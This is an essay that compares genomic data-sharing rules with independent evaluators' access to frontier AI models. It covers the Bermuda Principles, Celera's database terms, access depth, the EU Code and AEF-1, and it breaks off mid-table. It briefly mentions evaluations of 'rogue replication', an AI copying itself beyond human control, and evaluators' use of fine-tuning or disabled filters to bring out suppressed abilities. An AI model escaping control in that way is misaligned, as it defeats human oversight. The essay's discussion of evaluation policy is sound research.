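# Genomics Data Governance and Independent Access to Frontier AI Models

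## Genome data and frontier models as things researchers need access to

Genomics is the study of whole genomes, the complete sets of DNA instructions that cells carry. It requires so much data that laboratories have had to share it, and since 1990 funders, companies and governments have written many different rules about who may use that data, how soon and for what purpose. The developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now write similar rules for outsiders who want to test those models for safety. In both fields, researchers need access to something that somebody else holds. Genomics has a long record of which rules decided who could do research, and the question is what that record suggests for independent testing of AI models.

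### Genomes, variants and the value of pooling

DNA consists of four chemical units, which geneticists write as the letters A, C, G and T, and sequencing a genome means reading their order. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion letters, and most human cells hold two copies, one from each parent. Sequencing a person's genome usually costs less than $1,000, according to *Human Genomic Variation*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The resulting sequence is of little use until someone compares it with another. Researchers therefore maintain a reference genome, pieced together from several people's DNA, that assigns one letter to every position. NHGRI's *Human Genome Reference Sequence* describes it as a standard for comparison that is not the DNA of any single person.

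A variant is a place where someone's sequence differs from the reference genome. NHGRI estimates that the average person has about 5 million single-letter variants, 600,000 small insertions and deletions, and 25,000 larger structural changes, which together involve about 0.4 per cent of the genome. Most have no effect, but a few cause disease, and it is hard to identify which ones.

How common a DNA change is in the population is the best first clue to whether it causes disease. Daniel MacArthur, a geneticist, started a laboratory in Boston in 2012 and began sequencing patients with severe muscle diseases. In the BBC Science Focus interview *First studies from largest-ever human genome database released*, he explained that a new change found in a patient's DNA might be the cause of the illness, or it might be common in the population and therefore almost certainly harmless. His own patients'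 genomes could not show which, so his group gathered sequences that other teams had produced for studies of diabetes, heart disease and other common conditions.

Lek, Karczewski and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of protein-coding genetic variation in 60,706 humans*, measured how much pooling exomes, the 1 to 2 per cent of the genome that codes for proteins, helped narrow down candidate variants. They took 500 people at random from the pool, listed each person's protein-altering variants, and removed those with a frequency above 0.1 per cent in a comparison database. An average of 1,090 candidates per person remained when they used an older database of about 6,500 exomes, compared with 154 when they used the rest of the new pool.

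The pool also exposed old mistakes. Lek and colleagues re-examined 192 variants that earlier work had reported as disease-causing but that were fairly common in at least one population. Only nine had enough evidence to support a link with disease. The team chose these variants because they looked suspiciously common, so the failure rate does not apply to reported disease variants in general. One of the 192 was supposed to cause liver failure in childhood, yet the pool contained four adults with two copies of it and no history of liver disease. A laboratory with data on only its own patients could not catch such an error.

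MacArthur's database grew into the Genome Aggregation Database, or gnomAD. In *Variant interpretation using population databases*, Gudmundsson, Singer-Berk and colleagues (2021) count more than 140 principal investigators and over 60 studies among gnomAD's contributors, all of whom sequenced people for other purposes. The November 2023 release combined 730,947 exomes with 76,215 genomes (gnomAD, 2023). The database is more useful for some groups than for others. In the 2021 data, a person of European ancestry had on average 23 coding variants that nobody else in the database had, while a person of South Asian ancestry had 38. Gudmundsson and colleagues link this difference to how well the database represents each group. Patients with more of these variants get more test results that doctors cannot interpret.

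### Open, controlled and proprietary data

Unlike a fishery or a pasture, a data set does not run out when many people use it. Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones (2017) make this point in *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons*, a history of genomic data sharing. So when researchers cannot get data that already exist, the cause is usually the terms of access. Those terms fall into three broad regimes.

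Under open access, anyone may download the data without asking permission. GenBank, the US public archive of DNA sequences, is the standard example. The Human Genome Project, the international public effort to produce the first reference sequence, deposited its results in GenBank and its European and Japanese counterparts. It did so under the Bermuda Principles, a 1996 agreement that called for sequences to be released ideally within 24 hours.

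Controlled access gives data only to approved applicants for an approved purpose. The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up in 2006, has a public layer and a restricted layer for information that might identify individuals. A data access committee checks that applicants have good reason to see the restricted data, and users must agree to protect privacy and keep the data secure. Cook-Deegan and colleagues say these steps exist because research participants had not agreed to have their data posted on the internet. All of Us, a newer NIH programme, links genomes to health records. NIH (2026) describes its data as free to registered researchers, who work on it through a cloud platform. The All of Us Research Program's *All of Us Genomics & Multi-omics Quality Report* states that only people registered for a "Controlled Tier" can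 use the genomic data.

In the proprietary regime, a company decides who gets the data and what they pay. Celera Genomics, for example, sequenced the human genome in parallel with the public project and sold subscriptions to the result.

A genomic collection can have different access rules for its summary data and its individual records. Anyone can look up variant frequencies in gnomAD, but researchers must apply for access to many of the individual records behind those frequencies, which are held in dbGaP and similar repositories. Similarly, a company can sell an AI model's answers to anyone while keeping its inner workings private.

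### Frontier models and external evaluation

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run, copy or change the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell use of the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests and receive replies. Developers also save checkpoints, which are versions of the model from different stages of training, and most of these never leave the company. The developer trains the version on sale to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters may screen inputs and outputs. Because of these safeguards, an ordinary customer who gets no answer to a dangerous question cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the information or the safeguards blocked it.

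*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) splits access into three elements: which part of a model the developer makes available, what people may do with it, and which group of people gets it. The same three elements could describe access to a genome archive.

An external evaluation is a test of a model, or of a company's safety practices, by people who do not work for that company. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then a new OpenAI model. METR examined whether the model posed a serious risk by automating AI research or by "rogue replication", which means copying itself and operating outside human control. One measure was the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated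 this at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

Researchers can test some models without the developer's consent. The list of evaluations accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels the reports on GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) as partnerships, but a June 2025 report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen had put the models' weights online, making them the closest AI equivalent to a GenBank entry.

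### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms for depth of access from software testing. With *black-box* access, an evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, for instance by asking it several hundred virology questions and marking the answers. An evaluator can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones the evaluator thinks of.

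*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also includes in this category several kinds of access that no customer has: earlier checkpoints, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse, the model's raw reasoning, and the ability to switch filters off. An evaluator with a helpful-only model can learn a good deal about what the model can do without seeing its internals.

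*Grey-box* access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, or the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on one's own data. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to pick each possible next piece of text, so an evaluator can estimate directly how often it would give a dangerous answer instead of asking the same question repeatedly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and only deeper forms as white-box. Because definitions differ, evaluators can't tell much from a company's offer of "grey-box access" unless it lists the permitted operations.

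An evaluator with *white-box* access can see and alter everything in the model, including its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input). The evaluator might search the activations for patterns that accompany lying, or calculate which small changes to a prompt would best defeat the model's refusals. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which evaluators may run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. This partly addresses the security objection, which is legitimate. Charnock and colleagues concede that even log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture.

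Besides deep access to a model, evaluators want time and what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones in under three weeks, so deep access for a few days is less useful than it sounds.

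When outsiders get access during development also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, although some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo Research is an evaluator and has an interest in gaining deeper access. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives much the same account. It says that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces, and that the risks depend partly on what happens behind them.

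### Three arrangements for AI, and a timeline

Three arrangements could give independent researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Structured access lets outsiders use or study a model through controlled interfaces while the weights stay with the developer. A researcher API is a programming interface offered on special terms, such as free credits or extra functions. Public compute is state-funded computing capacity allocated to researchers. It lets them run models whose weights they can download, but does not by itself give them access to closed models.

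Structured access has the closest counterpart in genomics, which is controlled access. The two are most alike when companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that because some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, a few evaluators should see it and publish their evidence and conclusions. A dbGaP committee restricts access on a similar basis, but it does so to protect the privacy of DNA donors, while a company guarding a model is partly protecting itself. OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay for a team of six, with "scoped rules of access".

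In the timeline below, the genomic dates up to 2009 follow Cook-Deegan and colleagues.

- **1990:** The Human Genome Project gets under way.
- **1992:** US funders require genome researchers to deposit mapping and sequence data within six months.
- **1996:** Leaders of the project meet in Bermuda and agree on daily release of human sequence.
- **2001:** The public project and Celera publish separate human genome sequences one day apart.
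- **2003:** The project finishes, and a meeting in Fort Lauderdale asks users of early data to credit its producers.
- **2006:** dbGaP opens, with a data access committee for its restricted layer.
- **2007:** NIH requires the genome-wide association studies it funds to deposit their data in dbGaP.
- **2009:** A workshop in Toronto extends early release to large reference data sets outside genomics.
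- **2014:** The forerunner of gnomAD goes online with exomes from some 60,000 people.
- **2024:** Casper and colleagues publish their case against relying on black-box audits.
- **2025:** The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators of AI models.
- **June 2026:** All of Us releases data on more than 747,000 people, including 535,000 whole genomes.
- **September 2026:** More than 100 people sign AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for full editorial control.
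- **October 2026:** Anthropic announces employee-like access for a team from METR.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors, a step that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes but judges to fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

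## Rules that made laboratories release their data

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of human DNA. Biologists then normally shared data when they published a paper, sometimes years after producing it. The project's US funders had shortened the wait to six months in 1992. The Bermuda meeting reduced it to a day, and within two years the project's largest funders had written the rule into their policies.

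### What the Bermuda Principles required

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only a few hundred letters of DNA at a time. Laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, copied each fragment in bacteria, read the copies in short overlapping pieces, and used software to join the pieces into longer stretches called contigs. These first contigs had gaps and misread letters. In the slowest part of the work, called "finishing", staff then closed the gaps, corrected errors and marked any known genes.

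Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories were to release contigs of more than about 1,000 letters automatically, ideally within 24 hours, and to submit finished sequence immediately to GenBank or one of its counterparts abroad. These databases exchanged their contents every day, so a sequence sent to one soon appeared in all of them, and companies could use it as freely as academics could.

The meeting had no power to compel anyone. According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data sharing, the principles began as recommendations and became formal policy by early 1998. From then on, any laboratory that took the project's money for human sequencing had to release its data. During 1998 the project extended the rule to the other species it was sequencing: yeast, the bacterium *E. coli*, a nematode worm, the fruit fly and the mouse.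 NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, adopted the rule only in the divisions that ran the genome project, so it did not apply to their other grant holders.

### Daily release began with a worm

Maxson Jones and colleagues trace daily data release to the biologists who studied *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long. Sydney Brenner started this research in the 1960s at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England. Visitors to his laboratory later founded their own and divided the work by anatomical system, with one group studying muscle and another nerves. Each group needed the others' unpublished results, so they exchanged them at workshops and through a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, which also helped them avoid repeating one another's experiments. The Cambridge staff could share freely because their funding did not depend on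 publishing quickly. Sharing was harder for researchers elsewhere who needed results for a dissertation or a permanent job, and there was some friction.

In 1983, John Sulston at the Cambridge laboratory set out to make a physical map of the worm's genome, an ordered set of DNA fragments showing where each lies on the chromosomes. A single laboratory could best order the fragments, but it needed help from researchers who studied particular genes to place those genes on the map, so Sulston shared the map before it was complete. Computer networks were too slow for so much data, so he mailed copies on magnetic tape, and a month or more could pass between updates. In 1989, he and his colleagues put a nearly finished version on a wall at a conference on Long Island. James Watson, who ran NIH's genome office, saw it there and decided that the human project should adopt the worm researchers' methods,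 including how they shared data.

Until 1993, Sulston and Robert Waterston, his partner at Washington University in St Louis, held back unfinished sequence because it contained too many errors for colleagues to build on. They changed their minds because software had improved. *Phrap* assembled the short pieces more reliably, and *phred* gave each letter a quality score. In early 1994 the two laboratories offered unfinished worm sequence to colleagues who asked for it, with a warning about mistakes. Late that year, after a workshop on human chromosome 22, Sulston told Waterston that an absolute rule of immediate release would be a key step in gaining the community's trust. The public databases did not yet accept unfinished sequence, so the two laboratories put it on their own servers.

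In a 1995 grant application, the laboratories described how they would post any contig longer than 1,000 letters as soon as they had checked it, and send finished sequence to the public databases within two weeks. The Bermuda Principles adopted much the same terms a few months later.

Laboratories sequencing the worm shared their data for practical reasons. Those that could see one another's data were less likely to join fragments in the wrong order or sequence the same region twice, and everyone could follow the work's progress. With human DNA, money also mattered. Companies and universities were applying for patents on human genes, while worm genes had no comparable market. An inventor cannot patent something already public, so daily deposits blocked patents on genes whose function nobody yet knew. They did little to prevent patents on genes with a known medical use, which the project's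 leaders did not oppose. Part of the economic case for the project was that companies would make products from its results.

### Why the rule held

NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for about 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. A sequencing centre that rejected their terms would have struggled to find comparable money elsewhere. Scientists funded by other governments had to accept daily release to stay in the project, and China joined in 1999 on the same condition.

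The rule took hold partly because of money and partly because of who argued for it. Sulston and Waterston ran two of the largest sequencing centres, and by late 1995 they had produced more sequence from a single genome than any other partnership in the world. Sulston's Sanger Centre, near Cambridge, also held the Wellcome Trust's main grant, then the world's largest commitment to one centre for human sequencing. Both men already worked more or less as the rule required, so they had to change little and could show sceptics that it was feasible. If their centres had opposed it, the funders would have had to choose between the rule and much of their own sequencing capacity.

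The rule also helped the funders defend the public project. When Celera entered the field in 1998, some critics said industry could do the job faster and better. Supporters of the public project could reply that scientists around the world were already using its data. After the project ended, NIH and the Wellcome Trust extended early release to other large projects that produce data for general use.

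### Objections and exceptions

Scientists inside the project had good reasons to object. One was that unfinished sequence could mislead people who relied on it, which is why Sulston and Waterston had themselves held it back until 1993. Quality scores reduced this danger, but only for users who paid attention to them.

Another problem was credit. Scientists' careers depended on journal articles, and a laboratory that posted its sequence every night gave its rivals a chance to analyse the data and publish first. The project never fully settled this. It revised its rules several times between 1998 and 2003 to be fairer to the people who generated the data, and the Fort Lauderdale meeting of 2003 addressed the same problem.

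The conflict with commercial policy was the hardest to resolve because it involved governments. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encouraged universities to patent inventions from federally funded research. Germany, Japan and France had, or were preparing, policies for public research that were incompatible with daily release. Officials in those three countries made exceptions to their policies so that their genome scientists could agree to daily release and remain in the project. Even so, Maxson Jones and colleagues found that some national policies gave domestic companies limited early access to data, and that the partners usually relied on tacit understandings. The funders got every country to accept the principle, but apparently lacked the power to make them all apply it in the same way.

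### How well laboratories complied

Even the centres that had championed daily release did not always manage it. In late 1995 a Sanger Centre press release described immediate data release as standard practice there and in St Louis. Notes from a British meeting in January 1996, a month before the Bermuda agreement, record that St Louis was posting its data nightly but that the Sanger Centre, then the largest DNA sequencing centre in the world, was posting only weekly.

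The heads of some other centres thought daily release unrealistic or unwise and never attempted it, though they tried to release data as fast as they could. Release practices also varied among laboratories sequencing non-human species, especially those outside the United States and Britain. Compliance became easier after 1999, when the project concentrated human sequencing in its five largest and best-equipped centres.

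These delays probably mattered little to most users. A researcher who got a sequence after a week was still far better off than one who waited for a paper. Maxson Jones and colleagues argue that the project rarely, if ever, needed *daily* release to meet its goals, and that the standard lasted partly because laboratories and funders treated it as something to aim for. The history is therefore good evidence for requiring release before publication, but much weaker evidence for any specific deadline in hours. It also suggests that a funder can tolerate a fair amount of non-compliance if the few centres that produce most of the data are willing to cooperate.

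### The HapMap licence

Nobody could patent a sequence that was already public under the Bermuda Principles, but a company could download it, combine it with private data and try to patent the result. The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002, was particularly vulnerable to this. It recorded common variants in 270 people with ancestry from Africa, Asia and Europe to find haplotypes, groups of neighbouring variants that people tend to inherit together. A researcher who knows the haplotypes can test a few variants and infer the rest, which makes it much cheaper to search the genome for causes of disease.

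The project released its data as it went along, before it had enough to define the haplotypes, so a company could have added its own data, worked out the haplotypes first and patented them. The project's contributors would then have needed that company's permission to use the map they were building.

To prevent this, the project used a click-wrap licence, a contract accepted by clicking a button on a website. Users promised not to obtain patents that would stop others from using the HapMap data, and to share the data only with people who had accepted the same terms. They could still patent a specific invention, such as a test based on a link between a haplotype and a disease, as long as others could keep using the data. The project based this approach on open-source software, where some licences require anyone who builds on free code to keep the result free.

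The licence kept HapMap data out of the main public databases, which let people use their contents without signing anything and so could not accept data that came with a contract. Researchers had to keep HapMap data apart from the records they most wanted to compare it with. The consortium dropped the licence in December 2004. By then it had released enough data for anyone to work out the haplotypes, which made them public knowledge and much harder to patent. From then on, open release gave most of the protection that the contract had been meant to provide.

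One advantage of the licence over a grant condition was that it bound people the funders did not pay. This is relevant to AI because the organisations that hold the models do not depend on research grants.

### Who has leverage over AI companies

A similar duty for frontier AI would probably require companies to let outsiders test their models, with a stated minimum of access and time, but not to publish them. It would be difficult to find somebody who can insist on this. No public body pays for 90 per cent of frontier AI development. Developers get their money from customers and investors, on a scale that no research funder could match. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

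Investors are the closest equivalent to the genome funders, and they could make external testing a condition of their funding. But NIH and the Wellcome Trust were paying for a resource that everyone could use, while an investor in an AI company profits partly from what the company keeps to itself. An investor might still want outside testing to protect against lawsuits or an expensive accident, but a private report could be enough for that.

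AI companies also have objections. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another, and that a company's staff must spend time setting up and supervising access. They think companies can handle both problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated employee to coordinate the evaluation. They also point out that developers often choose outside assessments when no law requires them, which suggests that the burden is acceptable. This doesn't show that developers would volunteer for the deeper or longer tests that evaluators want.

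That leaves governments, which can set conditions on selling a model, and evaluators, who can set conditions on their own work. Both have tried.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has the strongest legal position because it can fine companies that offer models in its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts under its supervision, that sets out one way to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the part that covers external evaluation.

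Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers. Exceptions include cases where a company can show that a model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or where it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories must also give evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The 20 business days mentioned earlier are only guidance, so a company can argue that a particular test needs less.

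"Appropriate" is the weak point. Charnock and colleagues explain that under the Code it may refer to best practice, to the state of the art or to "more innovative" processes, with no account of what any of these means for an evaluator sitting down to test a model. They propose an interpretation:

| The Code's term | Access level that Charnock and colleagues propose | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
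| Best practice | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
| More innovative | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Their reading does not bind the Commission, but if it is right, a company could meet the lowest standard with the kind of access that Casper and colleagues consider insufficient for a rigorous audit. The Bermuda Principles were much easier to apply because a funder could check whether a laboratory had posted its contigs of more than 1,000 letters. A regulator who wants to challenge a company over "appropriate" access must first win an argument about what "appropriate" means.

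The Code has no penalties of its own. A company that falls short of it, or never signs, has to persuade the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU duty backed by these fines is vague. Genome funders imposed a precise duty but seem to have been relaxed about enforcing it.

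### The White House Accord

The US government has opted for a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. White House statements from December list SpaceX in place of xAI.

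The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

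The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is softer, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

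These deadlines are for appointing people, and as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its commitment in full by hiring an auditor on 31 December, and only then begin to negotiate over what the auditor may see. The Bermuda Principles, by contrast, set a deadline for releasing the data, which was what outsiders wanted.

The agreement also states no penalty for a company that misses a date. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations, but these seem a long way off because Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and Congress cannot agree on any.

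Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, regards the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, believes that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Two signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, described it as a start. The history of genomics gives some support to the hopeful view, because the Bermuda Principles also began as a voluntary agreement among the people who would have to follow them. But they became binding because funders at the meeting could make them a condition of grants. The White House has not tied the accord to anything comparable, such as government contracts.

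### AEF-1

Evaluators have also written their own terms. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, produced AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Under its access rule, which Charnock and colleagues quote, an evaluator needs "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

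"Sufficient" is as open to dispute as "appropriate", but AEF-1 ties it to a particular question, so an evaluator can judge whether the access was enough to answer that question. Prompts alone may show whether a product on sale refuses dangerous requests, but an evaluator testing what the underlying model could do without its safeguards may need more access. Charnock and colleagues add that common standards save time because the two sides have less to negotiate before each test.

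AEF-1 does not require developers to let evaluators in. If a company offers less than the minimum conditions, the evaluator can decline the work, or do it and disclose the shortfall in the report. Both options have drawbacks. An evaluator who declines, for example, learns nothing about the model and may lose the job to someone less demanding.

In this respect, AEF-1 is roughly where the worm researchers were before the Bermuda meeting. The people who do the work have agreed on how they want to do it, but nobody with money or legal power has yet required it. The White House deadline may help them a little. Six companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model. If most of those organisations insisted on AEF-1, companies would find it hard to avoid. However, this depends on whom the companies accept as auditors,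 which they decide themselves.

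## Commercial genome databases and their terms

The Bermuda Principles applied only to laboratories funded by the Human Genome Project, which did not include Celera Genomics. Celera announced in 1998 that it would release data every three months, and the project's scientists objected that this broke with daily release. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023) quotes Craig Venter, who led Celera, as replying that it was a company and did not have to release anything, but that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Private firms like Celera wrote their own rules about who could work with genetic data to protect whatever they hoped to sell.

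### What Celera sold

PE Corporation, a maker of sequencing machines, created Celera to exploit a fast new machine. Eisenberg (2000, *Genomics in the public domain*) explains that Celera's subscribers got the human genome sequence before the free version came out, along with software and annotations, which are notes on where genes lie and what they may do. Celera also offered data on mice, which researchers use to study many human diseases.

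Other database companies wanted royalties on any drug developed from their data. Celera planned not to charge royalties, according to Citeline's *Big Foot*. It hoped to become the industry's standard source and earn its revenue mainly from subscription fees as its customer base grew.

Drug companies paid the most. Pihl-Carey, writing in the trade newsletter BioWorld, names Amgen, Novartis, Pharmacia & Upjohn and Takeda as early customers, and reports that Venter said five-year deals were worth $25 million to $50 million. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, puts the price for drug companies in 2001 at $5 million to $15 million a year. These customers knew that the public project would release the same genes within about two years, but Williams quotes Venter as saying that "they didn't want to wait for it."

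Williams puts the price for universities at $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. The minimum was higher for British universities, where Times Higher Education reported in February 2001 that the smallest academic subscription covered ten named users for three years at $15,000 per user per year, a total of $450,000. Few research groups could pay that alone, so universities and governments bought access on their behalf. Harvard and Yale subscribed, as did Germany's Max Planck Society.

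Australia negotiated a subsidised national deal to give publicly funded researchers access to Celera's genome databases. *Bargain genome databases, but Australian researchers aren't buying* (Young, 2002) reports a price of roughly $4,000 to $8,000 a seat, apparently in Australian dollars. By July 2002, 26 institutions with 67 principal investigators had signed up, fewer than the sellers had hoped. One user said six papers would not have appeared without Celera's data. Other researchers thought the company valued them less than its commercial customers, and suspected the academic version had fewer features.

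### The terms attached to the *Science* paper

Celera also wanted scientific credit, and other scientists could not assess its claim to have sequenced the genome without seeing the data. Journals normally required authors to deposit sequences in GenBank or an equivalent archive. In December 2000 the journal *Science* agreed to publish Celera's paper while the company kept the data on its own website. California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* summarises the final terms, announced the following February:

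- Academic researchers could download a limited amount each week free of charge, if they registered and promised not to pass the data to competing database companies.
- They could have the whole data set on disc if a senior university official also signed the request.
- They could publish, patent and license whatever they discovered.
- Scientists at companies could look at the data but not use it commercially. For that, as Williams explains, they had to negotiate a licence with Celera.
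- *Science* would hold a full copy in escrow, in case Celera failed to keep its side of the agreement.

The weekly limit was one million letters. A typical human gene is about 17,000 letters long, so the limit would hardly have affected someone studying a single gene. But downloading a whole genome would have taken more than 50 years, so anyone who wanted to compare genomes had to find an official willing to sign. In an interview about the first version of the terms, Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute called the deal "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology" (Smaglik, 2000).

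Much of computational biologists' work is merging data sets and posting the results for others to use, and the ban on redistribution also prevented them from doing this with Celera's sequence. Celera said it needed the ban because competitors would otherwise repackage and sell its data. AI companies give a similar reason for terms of service that forbid customers to build rival models from a model's output.

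Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, argued that the agreement met the journal's policy because readers could get the data they needed to verify the paper. That was a reasonable defence for checking Celera's work, but scientists also expect to build on published data, and the terms made that much harder. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director who had advised *Science* on the terms, worried that academics would also start asking to publish without releasing their data. Kennedy later told Russo, in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, that the arrangement was "an aberration", though he would not rule out repeating it.

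### The case for Celera

Celera's defenders could point to private money, speed and the effect of competition. The company raised a billion dollars from investors, according to Start Up's *At Celera, the Swagger is Gone*. It promised in May 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years, and it published a draft in February 2001. The public project responded to Celera's arrival by moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and adding an early draft, a change many observers credited to Celera. If they were right, every scientist who used GenBank benefited from Celera, including those who never saw its database.

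According to Seachrist, Venter told Congress in 1998 that Celera would publish the sequence and so make it "unpatentable by anyone". Celera did apply for patents on genes in its database, but patent offices rejected most of the applications.

Critics had two main replies. The first was that Celera had an advantage because it used the data its rival posted every night while keeping its own private. Eisenberg points out that in such a race the secretive side always knows at least as much as the open one. The second, from the geneticist Phil Green, was that the competition had not been good for the project at all. The Scientist's *Public Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* quotes his warning that it encouraged "shortcuts that may compromise the ultimate result".

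Whether Celera's entry was beneficial is a separate question from whether its terms were. Williams, who found that the terms reduced later research on the affected genes, suggests that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data on those genes. Investors would still have had a reason to fund the work, and nobody would have needed a licence. This assumes that a government would pay a fair price to a company competing with its own project, which seems optimistic.

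At its peak, Celera had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers. In April 2002 its parent company moved the database business to a sister firm, Applied Biosystems, while Celera concentrated on developing drugs. BioCentury's *Applied Biosystems Celera Genomics Group sales and marketing update* reports that Celera expected existing subscriptions to bring in $62.5 million in operating earnings over four years. But new ones were becoming hard to sell because the public sequence was nearly complete.

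Celera opened its archive only when few people would still pay for it. It let its remaining subscriptions expire and, from July 2005, put 30 billion letters of human, mouse and rat sequence into GenBank. By then it had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the database, according to Agres in *Dueling Databases*. Much of what it released duplicated data that scientists already had, but they could use it to check for errors. Venter, who had left the company, hoped other firms would follow its example with data of "little or no commercial value", a phrase that Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data* quotes.

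### Companies that paid to make data public

Some of the most effective opposition to private databases came from drug companies, which could easily have afforded to subscribe. It started several years before Celera existed, in a contest over expressed sequence tags (ESTs), short stretches of DNA each copied from part of an active gene. Researchers could use ESTs to find genes quickly without sequencing the whole genome.

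Human Genome Sciences (HGS) and Incyte, two American biotechnology companies, built the largest private EST collections. *Intellectual Property Issues in Genomics* (Eisenberg, 1996) compares how they sold access. The table lists their terms alongside those of Celera and of two collections that drug companies paid for and gave away.

| Collection | What companies paid | Terms for academic researchers |
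|---|---|---|
| HGS, from 1993 | $125 million from SmithKline Beecham for three years of exclusive access | Free access to parts of the database, with a limit on queries and a claim on resulting products |
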